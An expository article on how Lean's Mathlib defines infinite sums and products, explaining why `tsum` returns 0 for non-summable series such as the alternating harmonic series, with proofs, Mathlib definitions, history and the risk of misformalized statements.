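# Infinite sums in Lean's Mathlib: why `tsum` returns zero for series that are not summable

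## Infinite series, Lean and the value zero

In Mathlib, the mathematics library of the proof assistant Lean, the infinite sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … has the value 0. This is a theorem, and Lean accepts a proof of it. The textbook value is log 2 (the natural logarithm, about 0.693), which *Elementary Real Analysis* (Klazar, 2026) also states as a theorem.

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks the proofs mechanically. In Lean the series looks like this:

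```
∑' n : ℕ, (-1 : ℝ)^n / (n + 1)
```

Here n runs through the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, the annotation `(-1 : ℝ)` places the arithmetic in the real numbers, and the symbol `∑'` stands for the function `tsum`. By default, a series has a sum in Mathlib only if the order of its terms makes no difference. This series fails that test, and `tsum` returns 0 for every series without a sum. Mathlib's documentation page for the definition, *Infinite sum and product in a topological monoid*, uses this series as its example of one that fails. The 0 follows from two deliberate conventions, both of which differ from what a reader of textbooks expects.

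### What a textbook means by the sum of a series

Analysis defines an infinite sum as a limit, since nobody can add infinitely many numbers one after another. Given terms a₁, a₂, a₃, …, the n-th partial sum is sₙ = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ. The series converges if the partial sums, taken in the given order, approach a single real number as n grows, and that number is the sum of the series. For example, the partial sums of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … begin 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approach 2.

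A series that does not converge is called divergent. The partial sums of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … alternate between 1 and 0, so this series diverges. The harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … also diverges. Its terms shrink to zero, but its partial sums grow past every bound. Nicole Oresme proved this around 1350, and Klazar's short proof groups the terms into blocks. The first term is at least 1/2, the next two are each at least 1/4, the next four are each at least 1/8, and so on. Each of these infinitely many blocks therefore adds at least 1/2. The partial sums grow very slowly. The n-th is close to log n + γ, where γ = 0.577… is Euler's constant, and it takes more than 12,000 terms to get past 10.

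Convergent series come in two kinds, and the difference is important in Mathlib. A series with terms aₙ is absolutely convergent if the series of absolute values |aₙ| converges. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + … is an example. Its partial sums 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, … tend to 2/3, and taking absolute values gives the earlier series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, whose sum is 2.

A series is conditionally convergent if it converges but does not converge absolutely. The series at the head of this section is the standard example. Its partial sums begin 1, 0.5, 0.833, 0.583, 0.783, 0.617. A theorem that goes back to Leibniz shows that the sum lies between any two neighbouring partial sums, so the first ten terms place it between 0.645 and 0.746. Without the minus signs, the series is the harmonic series, which diverges, so the convergence depends entirely on positive and negative terms cancelling as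 they are added in order. No partial sum is below 1/2, so the 0 that Mathlib returns is not an approximation to the sum.

How much hangs on the distinction becomes plain if one brackets the terms in pairs:

(1 − 1/2) + (1/3 − 1/4) + (1/5 − 1/6) + … = 1/2 + 1/12 + 1/30 + …

The partial sums of the bracketed series are every second partial sum of the original, so it also sums to log 2. But its terms are all positive, so it converges absolutely. Mathlib's `tsum` returns log 2 for the bracketed series and 0 for the original.

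### What Lean checks

Lean is based on dependent type theory, a formal language in which every expression has a type. The number 3 has type ℕ, and a function from reals to reals has type ℝ → ℝ. A mathematical statement is itself a type whose elements are its proofs, so proving a theorem means constructing an element of that type. People usually do this with tactics, which are small programs that build a proof step by step, rather than writing the proof out by hand. Lean is also a programming language, so users can write new tactics in Lean itself.

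The finished proof then goes to the kernel, a small program that only checks proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains this separation as a matter of trust. Tactics, notation and editor support are large and complicated and may well contain bugs, but if the kernel checks every finished proof independently, a bug in a tactic won't cause Lean to accept a wrong proof.

Mathlib builds on this with definitions of the real numbers, limits and infinite sums, and a very large number of theorems about them. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper by Google DeepMind and academic partners on a benchmark of 7,559 Lean statements, Mathlib is the largest library of formal mathematics available.

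When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement exactly as written follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in use. The Lean reference manual distinguishes the question “does the theorem have a valid proof” from “what does the theorem statement mean”. It then describes increasingly strict checks, all of which address only the first question. A user can look for the tick marks in the editor, print the list of axioms behind a theorem (which exposes any gap filled with the placeholder `sorry`), or run the stored proofs through the kernel again. The strictest check uses a tool called Comparator, which builds an untrusted proof in a sandbox and compares the theorem it proves with a trusted copy of the statement. Even after this check, the manual lists human error in the trusted statement among the remaining risks.

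The gap is easy to see with infinite sums. Suppose someone wants to state the textbook theorem in Lean and writes that the `∑'` expression above equals `Real.log 2`. This statement is false because the left side is 0, even though the formula looks right, and the kernel will accept a proof of its negation. The meaning of `∑'` comes only from Mathlib's definition, and the kernel cannot check whether that matches what the person meant.

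A misformalization is a formal statement whose meaning differs from that of the informal statement it translates. *Formal Conjectures* contains an example unrelated to series. A definition meant to describe the integer polynomials whose coefficients are all odd required the i-th coefficient to be odd for every natural number i. Every coefficient above a polynomial's degree is 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. The corrected definition only requires the coefficients up to the degree to be odd. Lean accepted the first version because a definition can be valid even if nothing satisfies it.

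Errors like this are common even where people look hard for them. The project behind *Formal Conjectures* has fixed 291 misformalizations. Of these, 252 were errors in translating a clear informal source, and in 103 of those 252 the translator had overlooked how Lean represents some type or operation. An unnoticed zero from `tsum` gets into a statement the same way. A later audit of 100 statements from the benchmark found at least 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable as written, and three claimed less than they should have. The project requires expert review, so collections with less scrutiny probably have higher error rates.

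### Why every function returns a value

Mathlib returns a value, 0, even for a sum that does not exist because a function in Lean must return a value for every input. A function of type ℝ → ℝ, for example, must return a real number for every real input. Division takes two real numbers and returns a real number, so `1 / 0` must also be a real number. Mathlib sets x / 0 = 0 for every real x.

The function `tsum` likewise has to return a real number for every sequence of real terms, whether or not they have a sum. Its definition therefore has two cases, depending on whether a sum exists. There is no general method for telling which case applies to a given series, but the definition doesn't need one, because Mathlib uses classical logic and, as Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, the axiom of choice “freely”. When no sum exists, `tsum` returns 0, which any type with a sensible addition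 has to contain.

A value of this sort, which a function takes by convention on inputs where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined, is a junk value.

Mathematicians new to the practice often dislike it. In *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Boldt (2025) reported “intense pain in my heart” and asked whether the advantages outweigh the risk of misreading. Jireh Loreaux, a Mathlib contributor, answered that they do and suggested, as an exercise, writing 1 / (2/3 + 4/5) with Mathlib's stricter division, which accepts a divisor only with a proof that it is invertible. The expression can't be written without separate proofs for 3, 5 and 2/3 + 4/5. For infinite sums, the same policy would require a proof of summability inside every formula that contains a `∑'`, even when someone is still trying to find out whether the series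 has a sum.

One could also add a third truth value to the logic for statements about undefined things. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, rejects this, partly because it would mean giving up classical logic for little benefit. Junk values require no change to the logic or the notation, but readers have to know the conventions.

### Misleading statements, consistent logic

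Boldt's first worry was that a division by zero might go unnoticed in a long proof, as it does in the schoolroom "proofs" that 1 = 2. In Lean, one such argument starts from the true statement 1 · 0 = 2 · 0. Lean allows both sides to be divided by 0, which makes both sides 0. To reach 1 = 2, the argument must then cancel the zeros, but the theorem that (a · b) / b = a requires b ≠ 0, and nobody can prove 0 ≠ 0.

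We can define x / y by cases, as the usual quotient when y ≠ 0 and as 0 when y = 0. This definition adds no axiom to the system, so it cannot introduce a new contradiction. Wayne makes the same point about consistency in *divide by zero*, though he warns that what suits a theorem prover need not suit a programming language. `tsum` is also defined by cases, so returning zero for series that are not summable doesn't introduce a contradiction either.

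These conventions do change the meaning of familiar formulas. Boldt observed that anyone who sees `a / b = 0` will conclude that a = 0, but in Mathlib b may be 0 instead. Similarly, a proof that a `∑'` expression equals 0 shows only that the series either has sum 0 or has no sum at all.

The harmonic series is the series 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … at s = 1. For larger s, this series defines the Riemann zeta function. `tsum` returns 0 for the harmonic series, but Mathlib's zeta function returns (γ − log 4π)/2, about −0.977, at s = 1. This is because Mathlib defines the zeta function by a different formula, which involves a division by zero at that point. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* includes the zeta value in its collection of formally verified oddities. Mathlib therefore has two junk values for what a textbook would regard as one undefined quantity. No contradiction follows, because the theorem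 that equates the zeta function with the series assumes that the real part of s is greater than 1.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function is zero. James E. Hanson noted in Boldt's thread that if the junk value at 1 had happened to be 0, some innocent-looking formal versions of the hypothesis would have been false for that reason alone. Mathlib's version explicitly excludes s = 1, although this turns out to be unnecessary.

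Junk values matter in practice now that AI systems write Lean proofs. Benchmarks count a problem as solved when the kernel accepts a proof, and developers can use the same check as the reward in training. A prover is therefore scored or rewarded on the statement as written, including any junk values, and if a junk value makes the statement false, no prover can prove it. *Maestro* (2026), a paper on an AI prover of the same name, reports formal disproofs of 22 benchmark problems. In one of them, from the Putnam competition, missing brackets had turned a convergent sum into a divergent one, to which `tsum` assigns the value 0.

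## How Mathlib defines an infinite sum

The 0 in that Putnam problem comes from the last branch of Mathlib's definition of `tsum`. The rest of the definition determines which series have a sum and what that sum is, starting with finite sums, which need no limit.

### Finite sets of indices

Let f be a function from an index type β to a codomain α, the type of the terms and their sum. For 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, β is ℕ, α is ℝ and f n = 1/2ⁿ. But β can be any type, such as the integers or pairs of natural numbers. Many of these types have no obvious order in which to take the terms, so "the first n terms" has no clear meaning for them.

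Any finite set s of indices has a sum `∑ b ∈ s, f b`. Because a set has no order, this sum only makes sense if addition in α is commutative and associative, and α must have a zero to serve as the sum over the empty set. Mathlib therefore requires α to be a commutative additive monoid, which is a type that has these properties but doesn't need subtraction.

Inclusion is a partial order on the finite sets. For example, neither {0, 1} nor {5} contains the other, but {0, 1, 5} contains both. The union of any two finite sets is a finite set that contains both, which is enough to define a limit as the sets grow.

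Mathlib expresses limits with filters, its general device for saying along what a limit is taken. The filter `atTop` on the natural numbers gives the usual limit as n goes to infinity, where a property has to hold for all n from some point on. On finite sets, `atTop` works the same way, and "from some point on" means "for every finite set that contains a certain finite set s". With this filter the definition takes one line:

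```
HasSum f a ↔
  Tendsto (fun s : Finset β ↦ ∑ i ∈ s, f i) atTop (𝓝 a)
```

`Finset β` is the type of finite subsets of β, and `𝓝 a` is the filter of neighbourhoods of a. The line defines the proposition that the sums over finite subsets tend to a as the subsets grow. The current version of Mathlib adds an optional argument `L`, a summation filter, and takes the limit along `L`. With the default `L`, the limit is still along `atTop`.

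For the real numbers, `HasSum f a` means that for every ε > 0 there is a finite set s of indices such that, for every finite set s′ containing s, the sum of f over s′ differs from a by less than ε.

Take f n = 1/2ⁿ and a = 2. Given ε > 0, choose N with 1/2ᴺ < ε, and let s = {0, 1, …, N}. The sum over s is 2 − 1/2ᴺ. Any finite set s′ containing s has a sum at least this large, but still below 2. So every such sum lies within ε of 2, and `HasSum f 2` holds.

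The textbook definition uses only the sets {0, 1, …, n − 1}, whereas s′ can be s plus any finite set of further indices. Once n exceeds every element of s, the set {0, 1, …, n − 1} contains s and is therefore one of the sets s′. So a series with a sum in Mathlib's sense also converges to the same number in the textbook sense, which is Mathlib's theorem `HasSum.tendsto_sum_nat`. The converse is false, since the alternating harmonic series converges in the textbook sense but has no sum in Mathlib's sense.

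### The branches of `tsum`

`HasSum f a` means that the function `f` has sum `a`. `Summable f` means that such an `a` exists, `∃ a, HasSum f a`. Both are propositions, so neither can be used as a number in a formula. Mathlib provides `tsum` for that purpose.

The theorem `tsum_def`, which anyone can look up in Loogle, a search tool for Lean libraries, gives the current definition in full. With the default filter it amounts to:

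```
∑' b, f b =
  if h : Summable f then
    if (Function.support f).Finite then finsum f
    else if HasSum f 0 then 0
    else h.choose
  else 0
```

The support of f is the set of indices at which f is not zero. If it is finite, `tsum` uses `finsum`, which adds up the nonzero terms. In *Difference between ∑ᶠ and ∑'* (Jones and Massot, 2023), Massot described `finsum` as "pure algebra" that can be nonzero only for finite support, and contrasted it with `tsum`, which uses the topology of the codomain. `finsum` returns a junk value of 0 when the support is infinite, but `tsum` calls it only when the support is finite. The condition `Summable f` holds automatically in this case, because every function with finite support is summable under the default filter, by `summable_of_finite_support` in Mathlib's *Lemmas on infinite sums and products in topological monoids*.

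The next two branches deal with summable functions whose support is infinite. Given a proof `h` that some `a` satisfies `HasSum f a`, the term `h.choose` uses the axiom of choice to produce such an `a`. The only guarantee about this `a` is that `HasSum f a` holds. A series of real numbers has at most one sum, so this guarantee is enough to determine the value. For 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, the value is 2.

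The last branch returns 0 for every function that is not summable.

Mathlib marks the definition of `tsum` as irreducible, so Lean does not unfold it automatically. Proofs about infinite sums rarely refer to the branches of the definition and instead use a few lemmas.

### Codomains in which sums are not unique

For real series, then, the definition would need only two branches, one that returns a chosen sum and one that returns 0. It has other branches because it allows any topology on the codomain, and in some topologies a limit is not unique.

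If the distance between two pairs of real numbers depends only on their first coordinates, then (2, 0) and (2, 7) are at distance zero, and anything that tends to one also tends to the other. The series with terms (1/2ⁿ, 0) therefore has (2, y) as a sum for every real y. Its support is infinite and (0, 0) is not one of its sums, so `tsum` returns `h.choose`, which is (2, y) for some y that the definition does not specify.

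When only finitely many terms are nonzero, `tsum` returns their ordinary sum rather than an arbitrary choice among the values that satisfy `HasSum`. For example, if only two terms are nonzero and both are (1, 0), the finite-support branch returns (2, 0), even though (2, 7) also satisfies `HasSum`.

Older theorems show the same difficulty. In the Lean 3 version of Mathlib, even `tsum_zero`, the theorem that an infinite sum of zeros is zero, required an assumption on the topology, as its signature in *Infinite sum over a topological monoid* shows. The current theorem `tsum_eq_finsum` requires no such assumption and equates `tsum` with the finite sum whenever the support is finite.

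The branch `if HasSum f 0 then 0` is newer and easy to overlook, because the source comment on `tsum` mentions only the finite-support case and the arbitrary choice. In the example with pairs, the terms (0, 1/2ⁿ) all lie at distance zero from the origin, so every pair (0, y) is a sum, and `tsum` returns (0, 0) instead of the (0, 2) that adding coordinate by coordinate would give. In the real numbers this branch changes nothing, because if 0 is a sum it is the only one.

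Sums are unique in a Hausdorff space, a space in which any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. The real numbers, the complex numbers and all other metric spaces are Hausdorff. By Mathlib's theorem `HasSum.unique`, `HasSum f a L` and `HasSum f b L` together imply that a = b, assuming `T2Space α` and `L.NeBot`.

`T2Space` is Mathlib's name for the Hausdorff condition. The other assumption, `L.NeBot`, excludes a degenerate summation filter, along which every function would have every possible sum, according to Mathlib's *Summation filters*. The default filter satisfies `L.NeBot`, so in everyday use only the Hausdorff assumption matters.

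To prove this for the default filter, suppose f has two different sums a₁ and a₂, and take disjoint neighbourhoods U₁ of a₁ and U₂ of a₂. There are finite sets s₁ and s₂ such that the sum of f over any finite set containing s₁ lies in U₁, and the sum over any finite set containing s₂ lies in U₂. The union of s₁ and s₂ is finite and contains both, so the sum of f over it would lie in both U₁ and U₂, which is impossible.

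### Two lemmas, and the sum of all natural numbers

Two lemmas connect `tsum` with the propositions behind it. With the default filter they read:

```
theorem Summable.hasSum (ha : Summable f) :
    HasSum f (∑' b, f b)

theorem tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable (h : ¬Summable f) :
    ∑' b, f b = 0
```

By the first lemma, if f is summable, then `tsum` returns a sum of f. This holds in non-Hausdorff spaces too, because every branch for summable functions returns a value that satisfies `HasSum`. The second lemma restates the last branch. Its contrapositive is a test for convergence, since it shows that f is summable if `∑' b, f b` is not 0.

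Once we know that the function n ↦ n is not summable, the second lemma is enough to evaluate 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + … in Mathlib. Textbooks treat this series as divergent, but we still have to prove that it is not summable under Mathlib's definition.

Suppose the series did have a sum a. Apply the definition with ε = 1/2. It gives a finite set s of natural numbers such that every finite set containing s has a sum within 1/2 of a. Since s is finite, we can pick a number m ≥ 1 that is not in s. Both s itself and s ∪ {m} contain s, so both sums lie within 1/2 of a, and they differ from each other by less than 1. But the second sum is the first plus m, so they differ by m, which is at least 1. This is a contradiction. No a satisfies `HasSum`, so the function is not summable, and the lemma finishes the calculation:

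```
example (h : ¬Summable (fun n : ℕ ↦ (n : ℝ))) :
    ∑' n : ℕ, (n : ℝ) = 0 :=
  tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable h
```

Here h is the fact just proved. The value 0 does not depend on the size of the terms, and the same argument gives 0 for 1 + 1 + 1 + … and for 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ….

It does not work for the harmonic series, because the terms 1/n shrink and adding a single late term changes little. One has to add many at once. Mathlib's *Infinite sums in (semi)normed groups* contains a suitable criterion, `summable_iff_vanishing_norm`. For a real series, f is summable exactly when for every ε > 0 there is a finite set s such that the sum of f over any finite set of indices disjoint from s is smaller than ε in absolute value. This condition fails for ε = 1/2, because for any finite set s, one of Oresme's blocks lies entirely beyond s and adds up to at least 1/2. So the harmonic series is not summable,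 and its `tsum` is 0.

The equation `∑' n : ℕ, (n : ℝ) = 0` is therefore true, while `HasSum (fun n : ℕ ↦ (n : ℝ)) 0` is false. Mathlib's theorem `Summable.hasSum_iff` states that the two kinds of statement are equivalent in a Hausdorff space, but it applies only to summable functions.

### Infinite products and their default, 1

Mathlib treats infinite products in the same way. `HasProd f a` means that the products over finite sets tend to `a`, `Multipliable f` means that some such `a` exists, and `tprod`, written `∏'`, returns the value. If `f` is not multipliable, `tprod` returns 1. This is the counterpart of 0 for sums, since it is the product of no factors and every multiplicative monoid contains it. Loogle shows the same four branches for `tprod` as for `tsum`, with 1 in place of 0.

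Under this definition, the product of infinitely many halves exists and equals 0, because the product over k indices is 1/2ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows. Some authors would say that this product diverges, because they require the limit of an infinite product to be nonzero. Mathlib's documentation mentions this difference and also lists the product of all natural numbers, `∏' n : ℕ, (n : ℝ)`, which exists and equals 0 because every finite product that includes the factor 0 is 0.

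If we shift the factors by one to get `∏' n : ℕ, ((n : ℝ) + 1)`, the zero factor disappears. The finite products grow without bound, so the function is not multipliable and the value is 1.

The default value of `∏'` is 1, so a real product that equals 0 is always a genuine limit, but one that equals 1 may be a junk value, as may a real `∑'` that equals 0.

In ℝ, the infinite product of halves converges to 0. For users who don't want to count this as convergence, the documentation suggests working in ℝˣ, the group of real numbers with a multiplicative inverse. Zero is not in that group, so the product does not converge there, and `∏'` returns 1 by convention.

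Mathlib's definition could have included the stricter notion. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat server (Lee and Loeffler 2024), Loeffler proposed a definition for products in a ring with a topology that required every factor to be invertible and the finite products to converge together with their inverses. Lee asked whether this wasn't just the ordinary definition with the extra condition that the limit be invertible. For real numbers it is, because a zero factor forces the limit to be 0, and if the finite products tend to a nonzero number, their inverses converge too. Loeffler then conceded that his version was "probably not the right definition". With the simpler definition, users can still add the condition when they want it.

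### From Bourbaki to the current library

According to its documentation, Mathlib's approach of summing over finite sets is modeled directly on the infinite sum that Mario Carneiro defined in Metamath, an older proof system. The documentation also cites the section on infinite sums in commutative groups in Bourbaki's *General Topology* (chapter 3, section 5).

The formula that defines `HasSum` is the same as in Lean 3, apart from the spelling of the names. Mathlib's *Infinite sum over a topological monoid*, the page for the Lean 3 library, defines `has_sum f a` to mean that the sums over finite sets tend to `a` along the filter `at_top`. The page includes a warning beside the definition that the alternating harmonic series has no sum. In Lean 3, `tsum` also returned 0 where no sum existed.

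Mathlib got infinite products later than infinite sums. In February 2023, during the move to Lean 4, Loreaux and Pechersky (2023) discussed getting products into the library "before the port hits it". Pechersky posted a draft that replaced sums with products throughout. It included `has_prod`, a property named `proddable`, and a `tprod` with only two branches, which returned a limit picked by choice if one existed and 1 otherwise. By the time products were added to the Lean 4 library, `tsum` had a finite-support branch, and the definition of products included it too. Mathlib uses the name `Multipliable` instead of `proddable`.

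Mathlib included infinite products by July 2024, and adding them changed how the source file defines sums. Mathlib's *Infinite sum and product over a topological monoid* defines `HasProd`, `Multipliable` and `tprod` explicitly, and the `to_additive` instruction makes Lean generate `HasSum`, `Summable` and `tsum` from them by translating multiplication into addition and 1 into 0. The line that gives a series without a sum the value 0 therefore reads `else 1` in that version of the file.

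## Why conditionally convergent series are not summable

The last branch of `tsum` gives the value 0 to both 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + … and the alternating harmonic series, although the alternating harmonic series converges. A series of real numbers is unconditionally summable exactly when it converges absolutely, meaning that the series of its absolute values converges.

### Absolute convergence and summability of real series

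Both halves of the proof use the criterion used to show that the harmonic series is not summable. A series is summable only if, for every ε > 0, there is a finite set s of indices such that every finite sum of terms with indices outside s has absolute value less than ε.

Suppose first that the series of absolute values |f n| converges. Given ε, choose N so large that |f N| + |f (N + 1)| + … is less than ε, and let s = {0, 1, …, N − 1}. A finite set t disjoint from s contains only indices from N onwards. By the triangle inequality the sum of f over t is at most the sum of |f| over t, which is less than ε. So f meets the criterion. Mathlib proves this as `Summable.of_norm`, for terms in any complete normed group. (In a complete space, every sequence whose terms eventually lie arbitrarily close to one another has a limit.)

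For the other direction, suppose that f is summable. The criterion with ε = 1 gives a finite set s such that the sum of f over every finite set t disjoint from s is strictly between −1 and 1. Split such a t into the indices where f is non-negative and those where it is negative. Each part is a finite set disjoint from s, so the sum of f over the first part is less than 1 and the sum over the second is more than −1. The sum of |f| over t is the first sum minus the second, so it is less than 2. The sum of |f| over any finite set of indices is therefore less than 2 plus the sum of |f| over s. The partial sums of the absolute values are increasing and bounded, so they converge.

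The second argument works because a real number has only two possible signs. If we split t into its positive and negative parts, the terms within each part cannot cancel.

Klazar defines the same class of series in terms of enumerations. He calls a series over a countable index set absolutely convergent if it has a finite limit in every enumeration of the set, and proves that this is equivalent to the finite sums of absolute values being bounded. He then proves that for every ε > 0 there is a finite set Y of indices such that the sum over any finite set containing Y is within ε of the total. Mathlib uses this property as the definition of `HasSum`.

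### Adding only positive terms

The alternating harmonic series is not summable in Mathlib's sense. Suppose its sum were log 2, about 0.693. Then for ε = 1/2 there would have to be a finite set s of indices such that the terms over any finite set containing s add up to within 1/2 of log 2.

Choosing the first ten terms, which sum to about 0.646, does not work because a larger set can skip some of the later terms. For example, it can add the 33 positive terms 1/11, 1/13, …, 1/75 and none of the negative terms in between. Those 33 terms add up to about 1.013, which raises the sum to about 1.659.

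However many terms we start with, we can raise the sum by 1 by adding enough further positive terms. After the first thousand terms of the series, this takes about 3,200 of them. There are always enough, because each term of 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … is larger than the corresponding term of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …, which is half the harmonic series. The sums of the positive terms therefore grow without bound, even if we leave out the finitely many terms in s.

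So for every finite set s there is a finite set t, disjoint from s, over which the series sums to more than 1. This violates the criterion for ε = 1, so the series is not summable.

The same thing happens with every conditionally convergent real series. If the positive terms and the negative terms both had finite totals, the series would converge absolutely. If only one total were finite, the partial sums would diverge to infinity or minus infinity. Both totals are therefore infinite, so after any finite set of terms has been summed, enough positive terms remain to raise the sum by at least 1.

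### Rearranging the terms

Moving positive terms earlier in a conditionally convergent real series can change its sum. By Riemann's rearrangement theorem, for every real number A, some reordering of the series converges to A. Other reorderings tend to +∞ or −∞, and others have no limit at all.

Klazar's proof gives a recipe. Add positive terms until the sum reaches A, then negative terms until it drops back to A or below, then positive terms again, and so on. With the alternating harmonic series and A = 1.5, the recipe begins

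1 + 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/2 + 1/7 + 1/9 + 1/11 + 1/13 + 1/15 − 1/4 + …

The sum first passes 1.5 at 1.533, falls to 1.033, and passes 1.5 again at 1.522. Because the positive and negative terms each have an infinite total, every stage ends and every term is eventually used. From each change of direction until the next, the sum differs from A by at most the size of the last term added before the change. The terms tend to 0, so the error does too.

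Some rearrangements have a sum that we can work out exactly. Take one positive term followed by two negative ones:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Every term of the original series occurs here exactly once. The k-th block of three is

1/(2k − 1) − 1/(4k − 2) − 1/(4k) = 1/(4k − 2) − 1/(4k) = ½ · (1/(2k − 1) − 1/(2k)).

The last bracket is the k-th pair of the original series. The blocks therefore sum to 1/4, 1/24, 1/60, …, half the sums of the original pairs (1/2, 1/12, 1/30, …), and their total is (log 2)/2, about 0.347. Removing the brackets from a convergent series can make it diverge, as in (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …. Here the series still converges to the same sum, by a theorem in Klazar's book, because the blocks all have the same length and the terms tend to 0.

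More generally, take p positive terms followed by q negative ones and repeat. After n rounds the sum contains the first pn positive terms and the first qn negative ones. If Hₘ stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, the positive terms add up to H₂ₚₙ − ½Hₚₙ and the negative ones to −½H_qn, where the subscript qn is the product of q and n. Since Hₘ is close to log m + γ, the terms in γ and log n cancel and the limit is

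log 2 + ½ log(p/q).

The limit is log 2 when p = q = 1, (log 2)/2 when p = 1 and q = 2, and 0 when p = 1 and q = 4. So the alternating harmonic series, rearranged with one positive term to every four negative ones, sums to the value that `tsum` returns. This is a coincidence, since by Riemann's theorem the series can be rearranged to sum to any real number.

The rearrangement gives a second proof that the series has no sum in Mathlib. Mathlib's documentation notes that permuting the terms does not affect an unconditional sum. If a series satisfies `HasSum f a`, its partial sums also converge to `a`. So if the alternating harmonic series had sum `a` in Mathlib, it would converge to `a` in both orders, and `a` would equal both log 2 and half of log 2.

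### What a sum without an order is good for

Textbooks almost always index series by the natural numbers, which already have an order. The author of a statement about a sum over prime numbers, points of a lattice or much else in Mathlib would often have to invent an order.

The sum of 1/n over all integers n, with Mathlib's convention 1/0 = 0, depends on how we add the terms. If we add them from −N to N, they cancel and the limit is 0. If we add them from −N to 2N, the terms 1/(N + 1) + … + 1/(2N) remain, and their sum tends to log 2. Both methods eventually include every integer. Under the default definition the function is not summable, so we don't have to choose between the two limits.

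The choice of summation scheme does not affect the sum of a summable function. For example, the numbers 1/(2ᵐ3ⁿ), indexed by pairs (m, n) of natural numbers, have the sum 2 · 3/2 = 3, whether one adds by rows, by columns or along diagonals. Klazar proves a strong form of this result. One can split the index set of an absolutely convergent series into any blocks, even infinitely many infinite ones, sum each block and add the results to get the same total. This fails for the alternating harmonic series even with just two blocks, the positive terms and the negative terms, because neither block has a finite sum.

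Excluding conditionally convergent series also helps with multiplying series. The n-th term of the Cauchy product of two series is the sum of the products aⱼbₖ with j + k = n. The Cauchy product converges to the product of the two sums if both series converge absolutely, but it may diverge if they converge only conditionally. For example, the series with terms (−1)ⁿ/√(n + 1) converges by Leibniz's theorem, but its Cauchy product with itself diverges. The n-th term of that product is a sum of n + 1 numbers of the same sign, each at least 2/(n + 2) in absolute value. Every term is therefore at least 1 in absolute value, so the terms do not tend to 0, as convergence would require.

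In day-to-day work, the main gain is probably reindexing. If g is an injective map into the index type and f is zero outside the range of g, then `HasSum (f ∘ g) a` and `HasSum f a` are equivalent by Mathlib's theorem `Function.Injective.hasSum_iff`. For instance, the sum of 1/p² over the type of prime numbers is the same as a sum over all natural numbers with zeros at the non-primes. The map g does not have to respect any order. For sums along other summation filters, the corresponding theorem must also carry the filter along g.

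The index type can be uncountable, but a summable real function f is nonzero at only countably many indices. For each positive integer k, the criterion with ε = 1/k implies that |f| ≥ 1/k at only finitely many indices. Every index where f is nonzero belongs to one of these finite sets, and a countable union of finite sets is countable. A summable real function on an uncountable type is therefore an ordinary absolutely convergent series with uncountably many zeros added.

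Mathlib's default notion of summability excludes series such as the alternating harmonic series and Leibniz's 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4, which need a summation filter that follows the order of the natural numbers. In most other parts of analysis, the sums that people manipulate freely converge absolutely, so the default seems well chosen, even if it surprises people who meet it through classroom examples like these.

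### Summable without being absolutely convergent

`Summable` is equivalent to absolute convergence for real and complex series and for series in any finite-dimensional real vector space, but not in every space. The documentation page *Finite dimensional normed spaces over complete fields* lists the finite-dimensional result as `summable_norm_iff`. It follows from the real case because each coordinate of a summable series in ℝᵈ is a summable real series, and so converges absolutely. Together, these d series bound the sum of the norms.

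This bound does not carry over to infinitely many coordinates. Let ℓ² be the space of real sequences (x₀, x₁, x₂, …) for which the sum of the squares xₙ² is finite, with the square root of that sum as the norm. Let eₙ be the sequence with 1 in position n and 0 everywhere else, and take the series with terms eₙ/(n + 1). The n-th term has norm 1/(n + 1), so the sum of the norms is the harmonic series, which diverges, and the original series does not converge absolutely.

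The series in ℓ² whose nth term is 1/(n + 1) times the nth standard basis vector is summable, even though the norms of its terms have a divergent sum. Let t be a finite set of indices that are all at least N, where N ≥ 1. The terms are orthogonal, so the squared norm of their sum over t is the sum of 1/(n + 1)² for n in t, which is at most 1/N. Given ε > 0, choose N with 1/N < ε² and let s = {0, …, N − 1}. Every finite sum over indices outside s then has norm less than ε, so the series satisfies the Cauchy criterion and, since ℓ² is complete, has a sum. The sum is the sequence (1, 1/2, 1/3, …), whose norm is π/√6, about 1.28, by Euler's formula for the sum of the reciprocal squares.

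ℓ² is not a special case here. In 1950 Aryeh Dvoretzky and Claude Ambrose Rogers proved that every infinite-dimensional Banach space, that is, every complete normed space of infinite dimension, contains an unconditionally summable series that does not converge absolutely. Their theorem even allows one to prescribe the lengths of the terms, as long as the squares of the lengths have a finite sum. The lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3, … are therefore possible in every such space, just as in ℓ². The equivalence of the two notions holds in finite-dimensional Banach spaces over the reals and in no others.

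So when the codomain is complete, `Summable f` is in general a weaker assumption than `Summable (fun n ↦ ‖f n‖)`. Without completeness, `Summable (fun n ↦ ‖f n‖)` may not imply `Summable f`.

### The same terms in different codomains

The rational numbers are not complete. The series 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + … with terms 1/n! has only rational terms, and its sum in the real numbers is e. In Lean one can write it in either codomain:

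```
∑' n : ℕ, (1 : ℝ) / n.factorial   -- e
∑' n : ℕ, (1 : ℚ) / n.factorial   -- 0
```

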